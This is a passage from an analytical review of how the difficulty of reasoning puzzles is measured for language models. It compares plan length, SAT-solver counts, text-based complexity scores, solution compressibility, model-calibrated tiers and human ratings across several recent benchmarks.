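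*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test on nine puzzles with six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. A program replayed every plan and rejected it at the first illegal move. Each puzzle had five or six levels, set by quantities such as the number of disks or the length of a cube scramble.

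All six models solved the first two levels of Hanoi. At the fourth level, every model except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 "collapsed", which here means it gave no complete, readable answer within its token budget. An output limit would produce this kind of failure. The budgets were large enough for the lower levels, and Utsho and colleagues deliberately kept them the same at the higher ones.

They expected real algorithmic reasoning to fail gradually as puzzles grew, and pattern matching to fail abruptly. But their own formula gives a reason to doubt this test. If a model gets each move right with probability p, its chance of completing a plan of L moves is roughly p^L. At 99.9% per move, that chance is 77% for eight disks, 36% for ten and 2% for twelve. Accuracy drops steeply even though the model is equally reliable on every move, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of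 moves.

Plan length explains accuracy less well across different puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces swap sides along a single row, and the shortest plan for n pieces of each colour has (n+1)² − 1 moves. Ten pieces of each colour need 120 moves, whereas ten disks in Tower of Hanoi need 1,023. Yet accuracy fell most steeply on Checker Jumping, where several models were failing by the second level. Most models also failed early on River Crossing. Both puzzles require looking ahead to avoid dead ends, so the difficulty may come from search. However, the levels of different puzzles aren't matched on any measured quantity, so the steeper fall may instead reflect larger jumps in size between levels.

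Models may have solved the Rubik's Cube puzzles without searching, because the prompt contained the scramble itself, according to Utsho and colleagues' list of inputs. A model could write the scramble backwards and reverse each turn. This could explain why all six models solved the first three levels, and DeepSeek V3.2 the sixth, although the cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 reachable positions. Utsho and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's result to "exceptional resilience in high-dimensional permutation reasoning". If the shortcut explains these results, they are not evidence against search as a source of difficulty. Giving models only the colours on the faces would remove the shortcut without changing the shortest solution.

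The study records how models did at each level but not how many positions a planner would examine, so it can't separate the effect of plan length from that of search size. The same-size comparison described earlier could do so if it held the length of the shortest plan fixed and let the number of positions examined vary. That number depends on the planner. A*, a standard planning algorithm, picks the position with the lowest sum of moves made so far and estimated moves remaining. With a perfect estimate and sensible tie-breaking, it examines only positions on a shortest plan, but with a poor estimate it may examine nearly every position, so an experimenter would have to report the estimate as well as the count.

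Some puzzles are unsuitable for this comparison because the size of the search grows with the length of the plan. In one of the nine tasks, the goal is to measure an exact amount of water using two jugs. With jugs of 3 and 5 litres, measuring 4 litres takes six moves, and a breadth-first search finds only two or three new positions at each depth after the start, so an instance with a longer plan almost always has a larger search. All six models solved the first three levels of this task and only Gemini 3 Pro solved the fourth, but plan length and search size would both predict that decline.

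### Who counts the steps of a deduction

For deduction puzzles, the step count usually comes from the generator. A typical generator picks a conclusion, adds a rule that leads to it, then adds rules that lead to that rule's conditions, and stops after the chosen number of steps. It then mixes in irrelevant statements. The step count is the length of the derivation the generator built, but the puzzle may allow a shorter one.

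Suppose the program builds a puzzle around this chain: Max is a sailor, sailors can swim, swimmers are fit, fit people sleep well, and people who sleep well are cheerful. Deriving that Max is cheerful takes four steps. If one of the added statements is "sailors sleep well", two steps are enough, but the puzzle is still labeled as four steps. A model that finds the shortcut will make four-step puzzles look easier than they would if they all needed four steps.

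Running a prover afterwards confirms that the conclusion follows, but the prover stops at the first proof it finds, which may not be the shortest either. *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* (2025) uses provers to validate its ProverQA puzzles and supplies the intermediate steps for each one, which guarantees that the chain is correct but not that it is the shortest. When rules have a single condition, like those about Max, finding the shortest chain is as easy as finding the shortest route on a map. It becomes much harder when rules have several conditions, because two branches of a proof can share intermediate results.

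Benchmarks also differ in whether they label puzzles by proof depth or by the total number of steps. A proof in which two three-step chains meet in a final step has seven steps but a depth of four.

The premises included in a puzzle also affect the length of its shortest proof. In one of Arkoudas and Batzoglou's tasks, models check a finished proof, and 95% of these proofs have at most 150 steps. The corresponding proof-writing problems may contain extra premises that the finished proof never uses. These could allow a shorter proof, so the finished proof's length is only an upper limit on the length needed. Some premises also appear in different but equivalent forms in the two tasks. For example, "if A then not both B and C" can become "if B and C then not A". A proof system that requires every small step may need an extra line to get from one to the other.

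### A complexity score from the text of the puzzle

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Phase Transitions*, combine the number of deduction steps, which they call hops, with a count of the logical words in a puzzle. Their Logical Complexity Metric (LoCM) is

LoCM = √(Σ weight(o) × count(o) + 2 × hops),

where o runs over the logical operators. "And" and "or" have a weight of 1. "Not", "all" and "some" have a weight of 2, "if" and "if and only if" have 3, and "either … or …, but not both" has 3.5.

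Suppose a puzzle has these premises: if Ann has the key, she opens either the door or the window, but not both; Ann has the key; Ann does not open the door. A two-step deduction shows that she opens the window. The operators contribute 3 + 3.5 + 2 = 8.5 and the two hops add 4, so the score is √12.5, or about 3.5. Repeating the first premise with Ben in place of Ann adds an irrelevant sentence whose operators contribute another 6.5. This raises the score to √19, or about 4.4, although the deduction hasn't changed.

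So LoCM mostly describes the written puzzle. It doesn't measure search, and computing it doesn't require a solver, except possibly to find the number of hops. The formula also needs a number of hops for puzzles whose correct answer is "uncertain", but these have no shortest deduction, because neither the statement nor its negation follows from the premises.

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models, mostly open models with up to 32 billion parameters, along with DeepSeek V3.1 and two small versions of GPT-4.1. Hops alone had a correlation of −0.370 with accuracy. The full weighted sum, LoCM, reached −0.391, or −0.399 after taking the square root. Adding the operators and weights therefore raises the variance explained from about 14% to 15 or 16%. Counting only "and" and "or" gives −0.358. The choice of count may make so little difference because all of these counts tend to grow as puzzles get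 longer. LoCM also had an advantage over the simpler counts, because Zhang and colleagues chose its weights by searching for a strong correlation with accuracy on a validation set.

The obvious rival is the number of premises. To show that LoCM adds something, Zhang and colleagues looked at accuracy within two ranges of premise count:

| Premises | Lowest LoCM | Second | Third | Highest LoCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
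| 1 to 5 | 96.8% | 95.3% | 93.1% | 85.4% |
| 14 to 17 | 77.8% | 66.7% | 61.7% | 49.6% |

Accuracy falls as LoCM rises in both rows, a comparison that most of the studies of logic-grid puzzles and random formulas lack. The first row is weak evidence, because a puzzle with five premises is much longer than one with a single premise, and LoCM probably rises with the premise count too. Length varies much less in the second row, where accuracy falls further, by 28 points. But the table omits the ranges from 6 to 13 premises and gives no sample sizes, so the figure of 77.8% could come from as few as nine puzzles. Individual premises can also differ in length, and the comparison doesn't show whether the operators or the hops are responsible. LoCM probably helps predict failure even after accounting for premise count, but it isn't clear how much, and the result is little evidence about solver-measured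 hardness.

The "phase transition" in the title is less convincing. Zhang and colleagues say that accuracy holds steady and then collapses abruptly past a critical score. DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy across the nine LoCM bins is 95%, 86%, 87%, 78%, 72%, 60%, 48%, 47% and 47%, with no single drop larger than about 12 points. Qwen3-14B has a sharper drop, from 70% to 46%. How abrupt a curve looks also depends on the scale, and the chosen square root stretches some parts and squeezes others, whereas the phase transition in random 3-SAT doesn't depend on the choice of units.

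Many of the models score near 33% on the hardest puzzles, the rate expected from random guessing among "true", "false" and "uncertain". A model that consistently favors one answer could get a similar score, as with SAT and UNSAT verdicts.

### Proofs by cases

Two deductions with the same number of steps may differ in structure. In a linear proof, each step follows from what is already known. A proof by cases considers each possibility in turn and reaches the same conclusion in all of them. Suppose a bridge is either open or shut. If it is open, Ann drives, and if it is shut, she takes the ferry. Drivers and ferry passengers both pay a toll. Ann must therefore pay a toll, but showing this requires a proof by cases, because the state of the bridge is unknown.

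In *Linear Reasoning Vs. Proof by Cases*, Ji, Shen and colleagues (2026) built PC-FOL, a dataset of problems that need proof by cases, with proofs written by professional mathematicians. They report that leading language models do substantially worse on these problems than on linear ones, and offer a theoretical explanation based on graphical models, which represent how quantities depend on one another.

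This gap suggests that a step count misses something that affects model performance. Length could still contribute to the gap, since each additional case needs its own derivation and so lengthens the proof. Comparing linear and case-based problems with the same total number of steps would separate the effect of the proof's shape from that of its length.

A puzzle can need a split into cases when worked forward even if a SAT solver can solve it without guessing. To prove that Ann pays, the solver assumes that she doesn't. It follows by propagation that she neither drives nor takes the ferry, so the bridge is neither open nor shut, which is a contradiction. The solver makes no decisions, so a decision count would rank the puzzle among the easiest. A model that reasons forward still has to work out that it should consider both states of the bridge. Ji and colleagues' result therefore points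 to a kind of difficulty that a decision count can miss entirely. A benchmark could record it by noting which puzzles need a case split when worked forward.

### Solutions that compress well

*Pencil Puzzle Bench* gives the most direct comparison between plan length and another predictor, puzzle type. Waugh chose 300 puzzles, 15 from each of 20 types, with five short, five medium and five long puzzles per type, measured by the number of required moves. Move count explained only 9.2% of the variance in solve rates (an adjusted R² of 0.092), whereas puzzle type explained 24.2%. The best model solved every Norinori puzzle, in which players shade cells in pairs, but no model solved more than one of the 15 Heyawake puzzles, which have different shading rules.

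The compressibility measure mentioned earlier did much better, at 38.5%. Waugh compresses the solution, a list of moves such as "mouse,left,3,5", with zlib and divides the compressed size by the original size. He argues that a model can extend a pattern when the solution is repetitive, but has to make a new decision at every step when it is irregular.

Waugh's figures suggest that compressibility does more than identify the type of puzzle, though he gives none for compressibility within a single type. It could identify type because different types use different kinds of moves. Puzzles that involve drawing lines, for instance, use longer commands than those that involve shading cells. Adding puzzle type to his three best predictors, apparently compressibility, grid area and the logarithm of area, raised the explained variance to 62.1%. Type explains 24.2% by itself, so the three predictors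 account for about half of the variance that type leaves unexplained. Some of that may come from area rather than compressibility.

Compressibility may partly measure solution length rather than difficulty. Zlib stores a phrase like "mouse,left" once and then refers back to it, so the extra bytes needed for the first few moves make up a smaller share of a long list. Suppose there is a fixed overhead of 20 bytes and each 18-character move then takes 4. A list of 5 moves shrinks to 44% of its size and a list of 100 moves to 23%, even if both are equally irregular. Move count may have done badly because Waugh entered it as a linear term, while compressibility follows a curve that flattens as solutions get longer. Entering the logarithm or reciprocal of move count would be a fairer test.

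The direction of the effect is also unclear. Waugh defines the ratio as compressed size over original size, so a high ratio means that a solution compresses badly. But he describes solutions with high ratios as repetitive and structured, and such solutions should compress well. R² is the same whether a relationship is positive or negative, so it can't be used to tell whether models solve the puzzles with regular solutions or just the ones with short solutions.

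The order in which moves are listed can also change how well they compress, without changing the puzzle. Each puzzle has a unique final board, but a player can usually reach it in many orders. Sorting every list by row and then by column would remove this variation. Calculating the correlation separately for each puzzle type would then test the role of type directly, although there are only 15 puzzles per type, and 49% of the 300 puzzles were not solved by any model in any mode.

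In Waugh's main test, models had to give the whole list of moves at once. In a second test, they could make moves one at a time, ask a program which rules the board broke, and start again if necessary. On the same 84 puzzles, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting solved 20.2% in the main test and 56.0% in the second. The number of required moves and the compressibility of the solution were the same in both tests, so many of the original failures must have depended on whether the model could detect and correct its mistakes.

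## What solvers do not register, and difficulty measured on models or people instead

Changes to a puzzle's text can also affect whether a model solves it. Someone can shuffle a formula's clauses, rename its variables, add irrelevant clauses or rewrite it as a story without changing the logical task or the length of the shortest proof. Such changes can shift a solver's counts too, as they did when Williams renamed Sudoku digits. The effect on models can be much larger, as it was for Llama 3.3 on Verma's relabelled pigeonhole formulas.

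### Formulas that need no long search

*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* tests such changes on 2-SAT formulas, in which no clause has more than two literals. Each clause can be read as two if-then rules. For example, (not x or y) means "if x, then y" and "if not y, then not x". A formula is UNSAT exactly when, for some variable x, one chain of rules leads from x to not x and another leads from not x back to x. A program can check this in time proportional to the length of the formula.

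The benchmark has four main families:

- *ImplicationCycle* formulas are UNSAT. They consist of a chain of rules from x to not x and a chain back to x.
- *EquivalenceCore* formulas are SAT. Some variables are free, and each of the others must equal a free variable or its opposite.
- *Backbone* formulas are SAT. Pairs of clauses such as (x or a) and (x or not a) fix some variables. The remaining clauses use other variables, and their literals are either all negated or all plain.
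- *MonoBridge* formulas are SAT. One group of clauses has only plain literals, another has only negated ones, and a single "bridge" clause connects them.

The researchers tested seven openly available models with 15 to 120 billion parameters. At each size they generated ten formulas per family and wrote each in six ways, for instance as rules about party guests or doors. A model that answered "SAT" also had to give an assignment, which a program checked. The table shows three of the models on formulas with about 50 clauses. Each cell gives the share of correct verdicts, then the share of valid assignments.

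| Family | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next 80B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImplicationCycle (UNSAT) | 57% / – | 82% / – | 12% / – |
| EquivalenceCore (SAT) | 100% / 8% | 98% / 8% | 93% / 0% |
| MonoBridge (SAT) | 100% / 83% | 100% / 62% | 98% / 13% |
| Backbone (SAT) | 100% / 98% | 100% / 77% | 98% / 72% |

All seven models gave valid assignments least often for EquivalenceCore and most often for Backbone, though ten formulas per family is a small sample and the families may differ in their number of variables.

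A solver's conflict count would not predict this order. In EquivalenceCore and MonoBridge formulas, a solver that propagates after each guess never hits a conflict. In Backbone formulas, which models solved most often of the three, it can hit one by guessing the wrong value for a fixed variable.

A simple shortcut would explain the order better. Suppose a model makes a variable true if it appears without "not" and false if it appears with "not". This solves every Backbone formula, because the only variables that appear both ways are helpers like a, which can take either value. In a MonoBridge formula, it fails to satisfy only the bridge clause, and changing one variable fixes that. It doesn't help with EquivalenceCore formulas, where every variable appears equally often with and without "not". The benchmark didn't test this explanation directly, but models did better on MonoBridge formulas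 when one of the two groups was much larger. The researchers attribute this to a similar tendency to give most variables the same value.

In the ImplicationCycle family, as with formula B at the start, a backtracking solver makes one guess and meets two conflicts, however long the cycles in the main test are. But GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 92% with 5 clauses to 40% with 100, which a constant number of conflicts can't predict. The number of clauses does predict the fall. Proof length would predict it equally well, because the shortest refutation of a cycle always has one step fewer than the cycle has clauses, so this family can't separate proof length from size.

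### Order, filler and wording

If a model worked like a solver, its accuracy should depend mainly on a formula's logical structure and hardly at all on its presentation. The researchers tested this on four of the seven models.

Shuffling the clauses changed accuracy significantly in every family, though only narrowly for ImplicationCycle (p = 0.035). Models did better on shuffled EquivalenceCore formulas than on the originals, which group related clauses together. The researchers suggest that this grouping led models to settle too early on a wrong idea of the structure. Moving only the bridge clause in MonoBridge formulas had no significant effect, perhaps because models often restated the clauses as an unordered set before starting.

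Filler clauses use new variables and are easy to satisfy, so they can't affect the answer. A solver may need extra guesses to assign their variables but never runs into a conflict on them. Adding 25 or 30 fillers significantly lowered accuracy in all three SAT families but not on ImplicationCycle. But EquivalenceCore formulas with 20 original clauses and 30 fillers could be easier than those with 50 original clauses, a difference that total length alone would not capture.

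In another test, the researchers joined a 50-clause Backbone formula to a copy of itself with new variable names. Models found this about as hard as 100 different clauses, and their written reasoning rarely showed that they had noticed the repetition. An ordinary CDCL solver wouldn't benefit from the repetition either, because the clauses it learns about one set of variables don't apply to the other. In this case, the solver's work and the model's difficulty do increase together.

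The six fixed wordings gave similar results, but accuracy fell by about 25 points when a language model rewrote each clause as a short paragraph in a spy, heist or detective story. Errors in the stories may explain some of that drop. An automatic check confirmed that each paragraph mentioned the right two characters or objects and gave each the right state, such as innocent or guilty. It didn't confirm that the paragraph said *at least one* of the two statements was true. A paragraph asserting both would pass the check but express a different rule.

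### Bias towards one answer

Llama 3.3 answered "SAT" on 88% of the UNSAT formulas in this benchmark, compared with 10% to 34% for the other models. It would seem excellent if judged only by its verdicts on satisfiable formulas. On EquivalenceCore formulas with 10 clauses, all of its verdicts were correct, but fewer than 2% of its answers included a valid assignment.

Other low scores have a different cause. Phi-4-reasoning-plus was right on just 32% of the UNSAT formulas, but it wrongly answered "SAT" on only 20%. The remaining 48% of its replies must have had no readable verdict. The model often ran past its output limit, and the researchers counted those replies as wrong. A low verdict score alone doesn't show whether a model is biased towards "SAT" or ran out of output space.

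This problem affects other yes-or-no tests of reasoning. In *ChaosBench-Logic v2*, Thomas tested 14 models on more than 40,000 questions about dynamical systems and reports that standard accuracy does not show when models favour one answer heavily or answer paraphrased questions inconsistently.

In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues show how a bias toward answering "SAT" can look like an effect of difficulty. They generated 320 random 3-SAT formulas with 75 variables at each of five densities from 3.5 to 5.5. Most models were almost always right at the lowest density and almost always wrong at 5.0 and above. A program that always answered "SAT" would produce much the same curve, because satisfiable formulas become rare as density rises.

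They also asked the models to report how many guesses they had made and how many contradictions they had run into. The solver MiniSat made by far the most guesses near the satisfiability threshold, but the models' reported numbers did not peak there. A model's own account of its search is therefore a poor measure of its effort.

### Matched SAT and UNSAT pairs

Zhang and colleagues paired each UNSAT formula with a satisfiable near-copy so that a model would not benefit from always giving the same answer. To make each copy, they flipped one literal, replaced one variable or deleted one clause, then used MiniSat to check that the result was satisfiable. They made 70 pairs for each number of variables and measured the share of pairs in which a model judged both formulas correctly, which they call the *Accurate Differentiation Rate*.

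A model that is right on every SAT formula and on 60% of the UNSAT ones has an ordinary accuracy of 80% but a pair score of 60%. Always giving the same answer yields a pair score of zero, and random guessing scores at most 25%, as with the Tseitin twins suggested earlier.

With 25 or more variables, most models without special training in reasoning scored below 20% on pairs, so their verdicts were no better than guesses. GPT-5 scored 79% at 25 variables and 35% at 50, but only about 20% of its runs at 50 finished. The 35% must exclude the unfinished runs, because counting them as failures would put the score at 20% or less.

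The satisfiable formula in each pair is also harder to satisfy by luck than a typical random one. Adding the original clause back would make the formula unsatisfiable, so every solution must make that clause false. If the clause has three literals, this fixes the values of three variables.

Zhang and colleagues plot the pair score against the number of variables but not against MiniSat's effort. Adding that comparison would take little work, because they had already run MiniSat on every formula. But GPT-5 failed only about 15 of its 70 pairs at 25 variables, so the sample is small. The test would have an 80% chance of detecting a link only if the failed pair's UNSAT formula had more conflicts in about 74% of comparisons between a failed pair and a solved one.

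A repeat of the test used 2-SAT pairs with up to 50 variables. GPT-5 scored high at every size, while Claude Opus 4 failed almost every pair with more than 10 variables. None of these formulas requires a long search, so unavoidable search can't explain Claude Opus 4's failures, but the number of clauses it has to follow may.

Translating a formula into another problem can also change a model's score. In *Vertex Cover*, the task is to pick at most k points in a graph so that every line touches at least one of them. Zhang and colleagues turned their 3-SAT pairs into Vertex Cover problems with the same yes-or-no answers, and GPT-5's pair score at 25 variables fell from 79% to about 27%. Length may explain much of the drop, since the standard translation turns a formula with 25 variables and 94 clauses into a graph with 332 points and 589 lines.

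### Setting difficulty by a model's accuracy

Since presentation affects models so much, it may seem better to measure difficulty on a model directly. *NOLLI* does this for 15 types of puzzle, ten of them in both English and Korean, which makes 25 tasks. Each task has easy, medium and hard tiers of 100 puzzles. Its developers set the tiers with a loop:

1. Choose generator settings that might affect difficulty, such as the number of givens in a Sudoku.
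2. Try a range of values and test a reference model, Gemini 3 Flash, on 100 puzzles per tier.
3. Adjust the settings until accuracy is 65–85% on the easy tier, 40–60% on the medium tier and 15–35% on the hard tier, with at least 10 points between neighbouring tiers.

For the eight puzzle types that are direct translations, they ran the loop in English and copied the settings to Korean. Of the 75 tiers, 72 fell within their bands. The other three were all copied Korean tiers, which were too easy by 2 to 7 points.

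The loop can find sources of difficulty that a size label would miss. In the Kinship puzzles, a model has to find the Korean word for a relative described through a chain of family relations. The chains have four or five links in the easy tier and only two or three in the hard tier, yet the reference model's accuracy fell from 77% on easy puzzles to 31% on hard ones. The hard puzzles surround the chain with 112 lines of irrelevant conversation instead of 15, and involve finer distinctions between Korean terms. Kinship is one of the seven types whose most obvious size measure doesn't grow with difficulty, but its prompts do get much longer, so the count of seven depends on how size is defined.

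A tier label describes a generator configuration, not a single puzzle. If the solve rate across the 100 puzzles in a medium tier is 50%, each puzzle could have a 50% chance of being solved, or half could be trivial and half impossible. Measuring each puzzle separately would take many more runs, since even ten attempts at a puzzle with a true solve rate of 50% give an estimate with a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

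### Changing the reference model

NOLLI's developers checked whether the tiers depend on the reference model by repeating the calibration for four tasks with two other models, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The calibration could reach the target bands with both. When each model attempted the puzzles calibrated on the other, accuracy fell from easy to medium to hard in seven of eight cases.

The exception was Korean Cipher, which requires a model to split Korean syllables into letters, shift the letters and recombine them. The original reference model solved 55% of these puzzles across the three tiers, but Qwen3.5-27B solved none. To make an easy tier for Qwen, the developers had to mix in many simpler puzzles that only required reversing the text. A difficulty label based on one model can therefore be badly wrong for another that lacks a required skill.

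The order of the tiers held up well across other models. NOLLI tested 15 models, 12 of which solved more than 3% of the puzzles overall. Pairing those 12 with each of 25 tasks, accuracy was lower on the hard tier than on the easy one in 255 of 300 pairs. But this is an easy test to pass, because the two tiers were about 50 points apart for the reference model. The result also doesn't show that calibrated tiers predict failure better than size does, since size grows from easy to hard in eight of the puzzle types.

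The tiers also kept their order in all eight tasks checked with newly generated puzzles, and 20 of the 24 tiers stayed within their bands. The other four missed by at most 7 points. With 100 puzzles per tier, the standard error is 4 to 5 points, so chance could account for misses of that size.

### Labels that move with the model

Accuracy bands become outdated as models improve. GPT-5.5 averaged 84.9% across NOLLI's tasks, so it must have solved at least about 55% of the hard puzzles, even if it solved every easy and medium one. The developers had tuned the hard puzzles to a target of 25%. They freeze the settings within each version of the benchmark and would release a new version if they recalibrated. This keeps scores comparable, but the "hard" label comes to mean only that the puzzles are hard for Gemini 3 Flash at medium effort.

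In training, this dependence on the model is useful. The method of Zeng and colleagues keeps a separate range of difficulty levels for each puzzle generator, starting at the easiest, and draws training problems evenly from that range. When the model passes 90% accuracy at the highest level, the method adds a harder one, and once the range reaches a set width, it drops the easiest. In their comparison with fixed ranges, this gave the largest share of problems that the model solved on some attempts and failed on others, which are the problems it can learn from. Fixed ranges became too easy early on or contained too many problems that were too hard. The levels are still settings such as array length, and the model's accuracy only determines which of them to use.

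Model-based labels can't explain why a model fails. Saying that a model failed a puzzle because the puzzle was in the hard tier means little more than that a similar model failed similar puzzles. A link between the two models' failures may only show that the models are alike. The settings behind the tier may suggest an explanation, as the irrelevant conversation does for Kinship, but testing that explanation requires varying one setting at a time. Solver counts don't use any model's answers, so a link between a solver's conflicts and a model's failures would be a finding about models.

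### Measuring difficulty on people

The Nonogram study by He and colleagues measured difficulty on people instead of models. The researchers chose six puzzles of the same size and density from 1,000 candidates. Two had the fewest MiniSat conflicts, two were near the median, and two were among the highest after the top 5% were excluded. Each of the 67 participants tried three puzzles, for a total of 201 attempts, and rated each from 1 to 5. Since nobody rated all six, the researchers ranked the puzzles using a statistical model based on pairwise comparisons.

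| Solver count | Rank correlation with rated difficulty | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | −0.26 | 0.62 |
| Propagations | −0.26 | 0.62 |
| Conflicts | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With only six puzzles, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link, though it makes a very strong one unlikely. Solver counts also showed no significant link with how long people took, how often they paused, how many cells they filled in wrongly or how many hints they asked for.

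He and colleagues did find a significant interaction between solver effort and experience. Each extra conflict raised the rating by only 0.007 points for a participant of average experience. It raised the rating by 0.031 for someone one unit below average on their experience scale and lowered it by 0.018 for someone one unit above. These estimates suggest that beginners tended to rate high-conflict puzzles as harder and experts tended to rate them as easier, which differs slightly from the paper's conclusion that experts' ratings are less sensitive to solver effort. With six puzzles, some other feature that experts like could easily produce this pattern.

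The strategy participants mentioned most often was to look for a "foothold", a row or column whose clues determine every cell. In a row of ten cells, for example, the clue "4 5" leaves only one arrangement, because the two runs and the gap between them take up all ten. The solver can fill in this row by propagation too, but a total count of propagations doesn't show whether a puzzle offers an obvious place to start. People who mentioned following constraints step by step rated their puzzles as easier, and those who mentioned guessing rated them as harder. These comments fit Pelánek's Sudoku data, in which the number of available moves predicted solving times much better than backtracking did.

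The study doesn't show whether conflicts predict failures of AI models. A model doesn't scan a grid by eye and may not easily find the same starting points. But the design would suit models well, because they could attempt all 1,000 Nonograms instead of six.

### Three kinds of label compared

| | Size settings | Solver counts | Model calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the label describes | a family of puzzles | one puzzle | usually a tier of puzzles |
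| Cost | none | often milliseconds per puzzle | 100 model answers per tier, for every adjustment |
| Stability over time | permanent | repeatable with the same solver, encoding, settings and seed | becomes outdated as models improve |
| Independence from the tested model | complete | complete | low, especially for models like the reference |
| Prediction of failure | good across sizes, none within a size | good across sizes, uncertain within a size | good across tiers for models near the reference's level |

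NOLLI's developers calibrated 51 tiers directly, so a single pass over them takes 5,100 answers from the reference model, and most tiers probably needed several passes. By contrast, MiniSat can solve a ten-by-ten Nonogram in milliseconds. Anyone can also keep a copy of an open-source solver and rerun it years later, whereas nobody can repeat the calibration if a company withdraws a commercial model, as it may.

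Calibration is worthwhile when a benchmark needs tiers that separate current models, because it reflects wording, irrelevant text and anything else that affects the reference model. Size settings are enough for a rough ordering, as long as the benchmark's designers don't assume that all puzzles at the same setting are equally hard. Only solver counts give each puzzle its own score without using a model's answers, but that score helps predict failure only if it correlates with failure among puzzles of the same size.

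NOLLI reports no solver counts and the Nonogram study tested no AI models, so neither can rank all three labels on the same puzzles. NOLLI's generators are public, so researchers could make this comparison for puzzle types that suit a solver, such as Sudoku and SAT. Running a solver on the 100 puzzles in each tier would show whether the puzzles models fail require more search than the ones they solve.
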